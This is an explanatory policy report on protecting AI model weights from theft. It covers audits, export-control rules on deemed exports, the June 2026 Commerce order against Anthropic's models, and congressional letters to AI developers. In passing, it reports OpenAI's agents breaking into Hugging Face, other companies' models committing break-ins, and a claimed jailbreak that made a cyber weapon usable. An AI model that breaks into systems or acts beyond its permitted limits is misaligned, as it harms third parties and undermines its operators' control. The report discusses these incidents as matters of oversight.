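Audits create a security risk of their own. To test a developer's claim properly, an auditor needs to know where the weights are and which systems nobody monitors, and a foreign intelligence service would want the same information. An auditor with files on five developers might be a more valuable target than any one of them. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring auditors to work on company premises and leave the records there. The auditor must still be able to choose which records to inspect, or the developer could show only those that support its claim.

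Redactions that hinder attackers can also hide failures. Anthropic redacts the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety and security goals, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. It gives the full version to its board, its trust and all full-time employees. A foreign service that had recruited one full-time employee could therefore read passages that members of Congress cannot, which weakens the case for withholding those passages from a vetted outside reviewer. METR's check of redactions in 2025 offers a compromise, in which readers don't see the hidden text but an independent reviewer confirms that the company had a good reason to hide it.

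The objection about speed is strongest against tighter security itself. Rosen said that reaching a higher security level would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers and limiting employees' access, which could slow model development. Competition makes companies reluctant to accept that delay. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* argues that the pressure to keep up leads companies to give security a lower priority, and notes that Anthropic said essentially the same when it weakened its safety commitments in 2026.

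In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had not given physical security the same attention.

Letting an outsider read logs would disrupt research far less than cutting engineers off from the weights. The main burden is gathering the records, which Anthropic already intends to do for its own purposes. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff. If it succeeds, an outside examiner could start from those records, and Anthropic would find it harder to refuse an examination by arguing that the records take too long to collect.

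## How do export controls treat access by foreign persons?

Records of who opened a developer's weights can also show whether the developer gave them to foreign staff, which American law may treat as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most commercial goods, software and technical know-how. Under the EAR, a developer can be liable for access that involved no theft, which may make it hesitate to report a theft.

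### Exports inside the United States

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, an export normally means sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. Uploading source code to a server in Singapore and carrying it there on a laptop are both exports. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

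A release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. For example, a Chinese engineer on a work visa who reads source code on a colleague's screen in San Francisco may have received an export to China, even though no file was transferred.

According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release either, because it reveals nothing, so a foreign engineer who could have opened a file for two years but never did has received no export.

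Deemed exports cover source code but not object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. A developer can give object code to a foreign colleague in California without exporting it, but emailing the same file to Beijing is still an export. The likely reason is that someone who runs a program doesn't learn how it works.

Model weights don't fit neatly into the distinction between source code and object code. They resemble object code because people can't read them as they read source code, but they are the most valuable part of the model. When BIS created a category for weights in 2025, it classified them as technology rather than software, so releasing them to a foreign employee would be a deemed export.

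A deemed export often needs no licence, because a developer needs one only if it would need one to send the same item to the employee's country. Items that the regulations cover but the control list does not name are called EAR99, and companies can send them to most destinations without a licence. The list has no category aimed at the code that trains large language models, so a developer can probably show much of that code to a Chinese engineer without a licence. Designs for advanced chips are more likely to need one. Some of the files that Linwei Ding took from Google concerned chips, but prosecutors did not charge him with an export offence.

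### Who is a foreign person?

The export control statute, as CustomsMobile reprints it, defines a foreign person as someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or another protected individual. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists refugees and people granted asylum among protected individuals.

| Engineer working in San Francisco | Foreign person? | A release counts as an export to |
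|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | China |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No | Nowhere |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, formerly a Chinese citizen | Yes | Canada |
| Iranian citizen with asylum | No | Nowhere |
| American citizen with parents in Shanghai | No | Nowhere |

The third row would be different under the separate rules for weapons. According to Boston College, those rules count every citizenship a person has ever held.

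Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, is a permanent resident, so he is not a foreign person under these rules, and OpenAI could have shown him any source code without making a deemed export. The senators asked developers how many Chinese nationals they employ, which would give a larger number than counting only those who are foreign persons under the export rules, because it includes permanent residents.

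In some cases, BIS allows a company outside the United States that lawfully holds controlled technology to share it with an employee from a third country after checking for "substantive contacts" with countries under American arms embargoes. These contacts include regular travel to those countries and a home, business ties or a salary there. Nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access" under this rule. The company must keep its screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer, and show them to BIS on request.

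### Encrypted copies and stolen passwords

A developer may keep backups of its weights in a foreign data centre without exporting them if they are properly encrypted. BIS sets four conditions:

- The data is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as effective.
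- The owner does not intentionally store the data in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

The condition about third parties matters most for AI developers because they often rent storage from cloud companies. If the cloud company can decrypt the files, the developer may not qualify for the exemption. The exemption covers only sending, taking and storing encrypted files. Servers need decrypted weights to answer customers, so a developer that runs its model abroad can't rely on the exemption for all of its activity there.

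The ability to access a file that meets all four conditions is not a release either. An intruder who copies an encrypted backup from a server in Ireland without ever getting the key has committed a crime but has not received the technology.

Under a separate rule, anyone who hands over a password or key knowing that this will cause an unlicensed release needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself. For this purpose, the rule covers object code as well as source code. An engineer who sells a login to a foreign company could therefore break the rule without touching the weights. If someone steals the login instead, the engineer has not knowingly transferred anything.

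### Are weights controlled now?

American export law formally controls the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the government has said it will not enforce this control.

The control comes from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The rule placed these weights in a new category, 4E091, and state AI laws later used the same threshold. GAO, the congressional watchdog, gives the rule's effective date as 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

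Two days before that deadline, BIS (2025) announced that it was rescinding the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation". Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission in a regulation and then issue a replacement rule.

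In mid-2026, more than a year after BIS announced the rescission, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that BIS had still not formally removed the rule. The version of Part 734 in force on 17 August 2026 contained a section on model weights that refers to 4E091. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, but BIS took almost four months to announce the rescission and then left it unfinished.

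An announcement is easier to reverse than a regulation. A later official could tell staff to start enforcing the rule again, perhaps even against exports made in the meantime. Pillsbury, another law firm, says companies are left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. It also reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement counted as a rule.

If BIS did enforce the category, it could do so wherever a stolen model went. American technology stays subject to the regulations abroad, so each later transfer between countries could need a licence. The section on weights also covers some models produced abroad in facilities that use controlled chips, including fine-tuned or compressed models, so a thief who compressed a stolen copy in such a data centre would not escape the control.

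The Export Administration Regulations do not cover software and technology that are freely available to the public, so developers can release open models without a licence. When BIS adopted the present definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a commenter noted that it did not seem to address material posted by someone other than the rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws deal with such cases. It is therefore uncertain whether a thief who posted stolen weights on a public website would end American export control over them.

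### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released on 9 June. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

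Commerce used an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence, which does not create a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

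Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a licence for any export of either model, any later transfer abroad and any release to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual website. The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it.

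The site describes the order as covering "non-citizen Anthropic employees". That description is too broad if, as Harvard Law Review reports, the letter used the ordinary legal definition of "foreign person", which excludes green card holders.

Anthropic got its access back in two steps.

| Date | What Commerce allowed | Who remained cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | No foreign access without a licence | In practice everyone, since Anthropic disabled both models |
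| 26 June | Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own | All other foreign users of Mythos 5, and all foreign users of Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Both models, without a licence | Nobody |

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's explanation of the first step, that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain partners. Lutnick wrote in the second letter that exports of either model no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could not access Mythos 5 for the first fourteen days of the eighteen-day episode, when the company might have wanted their help to fix any problems.

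### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, later gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak of Fable that made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, the company refused, and export control was a last resort. In an Axios report relayed by Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official similarly said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

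The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon would have had little to gain from damaging Anthropic. This makes the warning more credible but does not show how serious the flaw was.

Anthropic said the technique was narrow and essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if this were enough reason to withdraw a model, no leading developer could release anything. Cyber Security News reported that more than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

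Another reason may have been officials' worry that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this worry, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter with the company.

If the report is true, the government had evidence of foreign access and did not share it with Anthropic, the company best placed to investigate. With that evidence, Anthropic could have searched its records for the group's accounts and closed them. Instead, it had to shut out hundreds of millions of people without learning which of them were a concern. If the report is false, the order was unrelated to any known foreign actor.

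Hoefer describes two tests officials can use to decide when to control a model. The first is whether the model lets an adversary do something new, and the second is only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works under the first test, because rival models could find the same flaws, but fails under the second. There is a serious argument for the second test, since a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. However, almost every leading model has some ability that officials could call dangerous. Commerce did not say publicly which test it was using.

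The order also had drawbacks abroad. Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) wrote in a letter of 3 August that the share price of a Chinese AI company under American trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the suspension. They argued that customers who fear losing an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one. One company's share price is weak evidence of this, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) already advised developers and their customers to consider controls based on users' nationality.

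### Was using the models an export?

Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review, which drew on the letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item may help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

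The first provision fits the order poorly. It covers a short list of countries and a particular kind of user, whereas the order also applied to people outside those categories, such as a Canadian accountant. Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses it had in mind. The second provision is broader, but it still authorises controls only on exports, so Commerce had to show that answering a foreign customer's question counted as an export.

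It is doubtful that export controls cover a foreign customer's remote use of a model, because the customer never sees the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to a slow release because customers can extract the model's abilities by distillation, but it is hard to see why that possibility should count as a release when the possibility of reverse engineering object code does not.

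Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so if a model gave a foreign customer instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the answer could be an export. This argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would not easily justify a ban on every answer, including recipes and translations, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Whether the filters were that weak was the factual point in dispute.

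The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so judges may never rule on it.

This doubt does not extend to weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A control limited to weights would have affected the foreign employees who handle them but not ordinary customers, and Anthropic could have quickly identified those employees from its personnel files. The order concerned use of the models, so it is little evidence of whether foreign persons had gained access to the weights. No official has publicly claimed that anyone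 copied them.

### What investigators do with access records

In an export investigation, investigators first determine which category the item belongs to. They then establish who received it, what that person's immigration status was on that day, and whether the item needed a licence for that person's country. Access logs show only who received the item, and personnel records supply much of the rest.

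Suppose BIS is enforcing the control on weights and investigates a developer where 300 people can open a folder containing them. Sixty are foreign persons from countries for which the developer needs a licence, and it has none. A complete log shows that 12 of the 60 opened the weights. Potential access is not a release, so the other 48 don't count, and the developer has made at most 12 unlicensed releases. One of the 12 received a green card in March and first opened the files in May, which reduces the maximum to 11.

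If the company had kept only 90 days of logs, it could not separate the 11 from the other 49. BIS would still have to prove that a release took place, but the main evidence would be colleagues' testimony and old messages, and the company would have no good way to contradict them. Careful logs can therefore help an honest company as much as they help investigators, even though they also record its mistakes.

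A deliberate violation of export controls is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Nobody has established how to value a release of weights to an employee. If BIS used the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, the maximum for a single release would be $156 million, though a company would argue that the release had no transaction value because the employee bought nothing.

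Under its guidelines, BIS roughly halves the starting point for the penalty when a company makes a voluntary self-disclosure, its own report of a possible violation. The company first sends a short notice, then a full account with supporting records, normally within 180 days. A company that knows of a significant violation and deliberately does not report it can expect a higher penalty.

BIS gives no credit for a report if the government already knew about the matter when the report arrived. An AI developer could easily lose credit this way, because victims often learn of an intrusion from someone else. Suppose the FBI tells a company that its weights are on a foreign server, and the company then finds that it had also released them to foreign staff without a licence. The company can get credit for reporting that release only if investigators have not already discovered it.

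### Does a robbed developer export its own model?

The regulations have no general rule for stolen technology, but their wording mostly places responsibility on the thief. BIS requires authorisation for "any act causing the release" of technology, to oneself or to another person. An intruder who copies weights to a server abroad has committed such an act, while the developer has not sent anything.

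The special rules for encryption software support this reading. Under those rules, an export includes making the software available for transfer abroad without "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer", so a careless owner can become an exporter. BIS wrote no similar rule for model weights, which suggests that an AI developer whose weights are stolen has not exported them just because its security was poor.

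The answer changes when the thief works for the company. The table assumes that the weights need a licence and the developer has none.

| What happened | Who made the unlicensed export | What a report of the theft could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks in and copies the weights abroad | The intruder | Weak security |
| An American employee sends them to a foreign company | The employee | Weak supervision |
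| A foreign employee reads them at work, then takes them home | The developer, when it gave access; the employee, on leaving with the copy | The developer's own violation |
| The developer leaves them on an open server by mistake | Uncertain | Possibly a violation |

In the third case, the developer had already broken the rules by giving the employee access without a license, whether or not the employee went on to steal anything. Investigators tracing the theft would read the access logs that show this unlicensed release, and probably the logs of every other foreign employee on the team. By reporting the theft, the company would therefore also be reporting its own violation.

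Whether it would still report depends partly on how likely the government is to find out anyway. Let F be the penalty if the government discovers the violation on its own, and d the chance that it does. Reporting costs about F/2, and silence costs d × F on average. On money alone, the company gains from reporting only if d is above one half. If BIS adds 50% to the penalty for deliberate silence, the comparison is:

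F/2 < d × 1.5F, or d > 1/3

Thefts by skilled foreign services are seldom discovered, so the chance of discovery could well be below a third. Companies with many unlicensed releases and few logs need the discount most, but they may also be the least likely to be caught. Many would still report, out of duty or because an employee might report first.

This fear should be small for weights now, because BIS is not enforcing the control and a developer has little to confess. It would grow if BIS revived the control without saying how it would treat victims of theft. Commerce could reduce it by promising not to use a prompt report of a theft as evidence of the company's own unlicensed releases, much as the pending federal rule on cyber incidents would keep required reports out of court. The promise should not cover a company that already knew it needed licences and ignored the requirement, or reporting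 a theft would become an easy way to escape penalties for earlier violations.

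## What has Congress asked developers, and what can it do with the answers?

Members of Congress can ask a developer about a theft without waiting for the developer to report it. In 2026 they sent two sets of letters about model weights and a third set asking OpenAI and Anthropic for the logs of break-ins by the companies' own models. None of the letters could force a company to reply.

### The letters about weights

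On 29 April, Senators Grassley and Banks sent the same nine questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked for written answers by 26 May, according to the letter published by Senator Banks's office. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave the deadline as 20 May, but the published letter is the more reliable source.

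The senators asked how each company vets its staff, how many people have privileged access to its weights, and how many of those people are Chinese nationals. They also asked whether the company believes it can secure its weights, what its policy is for reporting a theft to the government, and what help it wants from Congress. They did not ask in any of the nine questions whether a theft had happened, so a company could answer them all fully without disclosing one.

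Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked more directly. On 30 September he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (which the senators had addressed as xAI). Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, that Khanna wanted data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and asked about their defences against such theft. Khanna warned that if China stole an advanced model's weights, it could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click.

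Khanna did not write to Microsoft or Amazon, though the senators had. This leaves a gap, because cloud companies run other developers' models on their own servers. If someone tried to steal a model there, the evidence might exist only in the cloud company's records.

The senators did not say whether they would publish the answers. Reuters reported on Khanna's letters the week he sent them, and the companies had not yet responded to its requests for comment.

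### Which questions could a developer answer from its records?

The sample answers in this table are invented. Each could be true of a company that had lost its weights.

| Question | Where a real answer would come from | A true answer that reveals little |
|---|---|---|
| How many people have privileged access to weights? | Permission lists, including old ones | "Fewer than 50 employees have standing access." |
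| How many of them are Chinese nationals? | Permission lists matched with personnel files | "We comply with all export and employment laws." |
| Can you robustly secure your weights? | Attempted thefts by hired testers; outside reviews | "We invest heavily in security and improve it constantly." |
| Would you tell the government about a theft? | The company's written policy | "We would notify the authorities as the law requires." |
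| What attempts on your weights do you know of? | Alerts and incident reports | "We are not aware of any successful attempt." |

The senators asked about "direct or indirect privileged access" but did not define it, so companies could count the people who have it in different ways. Suppose 40 engineers can open a company's weight files, another 60 administrators could give themselves permission to, and 500 more people can run programs on servers that hold decrypted weights. The company could honestly answer 40, 100 or 600. If each of the nine companies chose its own definition, the senators could not compare their answers, and comparison is the main advantage of sending everyone the same letter.

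The senators also asked how the number had changed over time. A permission list shows who has access today, so a company can say who had access in 2024 only if it kept old copies of the list or a record of every change to it.

Chinese nationals are harder to count. A developer knows the nationality of employees whose visas it sponsors, but it may have no record of a green card holder's citizenship, because permanent residents don't give it on the federal form used to check the right to work. To get an accurate count, the developer might have to ask employees about their citizenship.

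The senators then asked which roles, if any, are closed to Chinese nationals. American law restricts discrimination by national origin and protects many green card holders from rejection over their citizenship. A company that listed several closed roles might be admitting that it broke the law, unless another law or a government contract required the restriction. If it answered "none", it might look careless to the senators. Many companies would probably have their lawyers write this answer.

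The question about security is about what the company believes, which cannot be established from logs. An honest answer would probably be "no" for most of the nine companies. Two weeks before the senators wrote, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, told a House hearing that the United States could not protect its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them. Anthropic has since conceded that its protections do not cover the most capable state attackers. The senators' follow-up question, about what a company would need to reach that level of security, could produce more useful answers than the first.

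A company can fully answer the question about notifying the government from its own documents. The senators asked about cases in which a company "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that a foreign-linked actor reached its weights, so a policy that starts only once a theft is confirmed wouldn't cover all of these cases. They also told any company without a policy to say so and explain why. A promise to notify the authorities "as the law requires" commits a developer to very little, because the state AI laws don't apply until a theft has injured someone.

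This question is the most useful of the nine, since Congress could act on either answer. A law requiring companies to call the FBI within a day of suspecting a theft would add almost no burden if all nine companies already planned to do so. If none had such a plan, Congress would have good evidence that the law was needed.

Khanna's question is the only one about real events, but the answer depends on what a company has noticed. An intruder caught in the email system might have been looking for the weights or for salary data, and the company often can't tell which. So it could report every phishing email as an attempt on its weights, or report nothing.

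Comparing the developers' answers could also mislead Congress. Suppose two developers each face 80 attempts in a year, and one notices 60 while the other notices 5. The first would appear to be targeted twelve times as often, even though the second has missed 75 attempts and is in much more danger. Khanna would need to ask how each company discovered the attempts it reported, and how often it catches testers it has hired to break in.

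### What if a company won't answer?

A company that ignores a letter faces bad publicity but no legal penalty. Lying in a committee's investigation is a federal crime even when the witness is not under oath. The law less clearly covers a reply to members who write on their own behalf.

A briefing is quicker and lets members ask follow-up questions. Companies may also speak more freely in private, but people who did not attend cannot check what they said. Axios reported in April that Congress was holding classified briefings with leading AI companies. At a House cybersecurity hearing in June, the chairman said his committee had held roundtables, hearings and briefings with the leading AI laboratories, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript.

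Classified sessions also let members compare the company's account of a suspected theft by a foreign government with that of the intelligence agencies. If a developer truthfully says that it has no evidence of access, but the FBI has seen its weights on a server abroad, only people who hear both accounts will know that the weights were taken without the developer detecting it.

A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents or an executive to testify. Refusing to comply can lead to a conviction for contempt of Congress and up to a year in prison, though the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. As chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley could seek a subpoena if the companies ignored him, but he would need the agreement of the committee's senior Democrat or a vote of its members.

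Khanna has no such option, because his party is in the minority. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explains that minority members can't call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. These powers belong to whichever party holds the majority, and House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, which will next happen in January 2027. A company that expects the minority party to take over a committee may therefore have some reason to answer a letter it could safely ignore today.

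The senators did not tell the companies to keep their records, so evidence could have been deleted before anyone looked at it. By the 26 May deadline, a developer that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no logs from before 25 February. A request to preserve logs takes one sentence and should come first in any letter from Congress about a possible theft.

### The demand for OpenAI's logs

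In one of their nine questions, Grassley and Banks had asked each company what it would tell the government if one of its models threatened national security by acting against its operator's intent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, some members of Congress asked for the evidence itself.

On 10 August, 29 members led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to release its logs of the incident to the public and answer a list of questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar and Matsui also led a similar letter to Anthropic about break-ins by its models. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*, that letter had 22 signatures, and a third letter, with 20, asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to hold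 hearings.

The Next Web counted 23 questions in the letter to OpenAI. Some were requests for dates, such as when testing began and when OpenAI could have stopped it. One was how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its permitted limits. The last was what OpenAI still did not know about the incident.

That last question would improve any letter about stolen weights. A company that says it has no evidence of access might have searched everything or almost nothing. If it also has to list what it doesn't know, it must disclose any servers without logs and any months of deleted records, or risk someone finding the omission later.

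OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It pointed to a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, its technical reports, and outside assessments by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs. In a statement from his office on 2 September, he also said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation. He gave Anthropic until 15 September to answer fully, complaining that the company had mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about their results.

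Casar's point about scope is fair. OpenAI had given Congress more than assurances, since outsiders had examined the incident. But METR described its work as a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and such an investigation can be accurate without establishing what happened to every password the agents reached.

His demand that OpenAI publish the logs is harder to defend. Raw logs can contain passwords, network addresses and working instructions for a break-in. If the intruder were a foreign intelligence service, publishing them would also show the service which of its actions the company had noticed. A committee could get most of the benefit by sending a technical expert to the company to read the full logs, choose which ones to check and report back in a closed session. The committee would probably need to threaten a subpoena, which Casar could not do.

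A letter of 31 July, published by House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats (2026), requested a briefing from OpenAI, partly because the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. The Next Web reported that fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the incident. In September, senators from both parties also sent OpenAI questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

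The Next Web argued in August that the companies kept the initiative because every fact Congress was asking about had come from a blog post by the company responsible. This is slightly unfair to Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on itself five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The problem could be worse with stolen weights, because there might be no second company to notice the theft.

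### From OpenAI's memo to the November report

Companies have given Congress much more information about distillation. That information can be traced from a developer's memo to a set of recommendations.

In February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China its memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation. On 16 April the committee held a hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge. The committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026) records that Khanna asked whether distillation was the most significant way for China to acquire advanced models illicitly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it a major issue, on a similar level to access to computing power. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, attributed China's rapid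 progress to the same two causes.

Mahmood brought up the weights. He also recommended giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, about $50 million to $100 million a year. Khanna sent his letters about weights five months later. The hearing may have prompted them, though Reuters did not report that it did.

A week after the hearing, the White House issued its memo on distillation. On 29 April, the day Grassley and Banks sent their letters, two Republican chairmen announced a joint investigation. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cited concern about unauthorised distillation as part of the background, but the investigation was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. The committees wrote first to Airbnb and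 Anysphere, and later to DoorDash.

These inquiries went further than the letters about weights. According to the foreword of the final report from the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee, investigators requested documents, reviewed companies' internal evaluations of the models, held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and researchers, and received classified briefings. They could therefore compare what a company told them with what its staff had written.

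The two committees published the report on 20 November. They found that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The foreword cites federal investigations and refers to the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI. If OpenAI and Anthropic supplied some of the evidence behind the advisory, a company's memo, an official warning and a congressional report could all rest partly on the same customer records. A reader who counted them as three independent confirmations would be too confident.

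The report makes twelve recommendations, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They sorted the recommendations into five groups, and the longest is headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses".

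Developers and their allies had been asking for something similar. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* quotes OpenAI as saying the government must work with industry on best practices for defending against distillation. The institute, where Mahmood directs AI work, added that the government could help companies and security agencies share threat intelligence. This could also help with stolen weights, for example if an agency warned every developer about a server that an intruder had used against one of them.

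The report came nine months after OpenAI's memo, and its recommendations are not binding until an agency or Congress adopts them. The chairmen cite a discouraging precedent from 2012, when the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers kept buying the equipment, and years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

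The distillation case is also a poor guide to how developers would respond to a theft of weights. OpenAI had good reasons to tell Congress about distillation, because it was accusing its competitors of cheating and could present itself as their victim. A company that reported stolen weights would be admitting that its security had failed. Congress can expect developers to report distillation voluntarily, but it will probably need to require them by law to report stolen weights.

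### Writing the duty into law

Congress has known about the problem since at least May 2025, when the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the theft of AI secrets, including weights. Nicholas Andersen, a former Trump administration cyber official, said at the hearing that it might be time to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure (The Washington Times (2025)). That label could matter because the pending federal rule on reporting cyberattacks applies to critical infrastructure sectors.

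One route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets policy for the Pentagon each year. Under Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must write security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into its contracts. The requirements must address theft and insider threats, and unlike the state AI laws, they cover source code as well as weights. But they apply only to companies that do business with the Pentagon. The section is mainly about preventing theft, so it would not fill the gap in reporting duties.

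Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a different power in July. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model and fine the company up to $20 million a day for refusing. The Next Web predicted that the bill would not advance in this Congress. Even if it passed, it would do little about stolen weights, because a shutdown order can't reach a copy on a server in another country.

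A better law would address the weaknesses of the letters by requiring developers to create the records that Congress is now asking them to describe. It would define indirect access so that every company counted the same kinds of people. It would also require developers to keep access logs long enough to cover a typical spying operation, and to report a suspected theft even if no one has been hurt.

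### Do these inquiries serve politics or expose secrets?

Chinese state media dismissed part of the joint investigation as politics. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who said the lawmakers wanted to slow the spread of Chinese models, and that doing so would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that view, and its article did not concern the letters about weights. But the point about cost is reasonable, since the committees' own report says American companies choose Chinese models partly for their low price.

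Party politics probably also influenced the questions. Grassley and Banks, both Republicans, asked about Chinese employees, while Casar and his fellow Democrats asked about companies' possible negligence and about regulation. Khanna asked about China too, but told Reuters that Silicon Valley billionaires could not be trusted to write the rules that keep people safe. The less useful letters also seem to get more publicity. The Next Web observed that almost every report on Casar's three letters covered the demand for hearings, which needed Johnson's consent, and that hardly any covered the detailed questions to the companies.

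Khanna's request for known attempts would be worth answering whoever sent it, even if the motive was political. The senators' request for a count of Chinese nationals is weaker, because the number alone wouldn't show whether anyone misused their access, and a politician could easily quote it as evidence of misuse.

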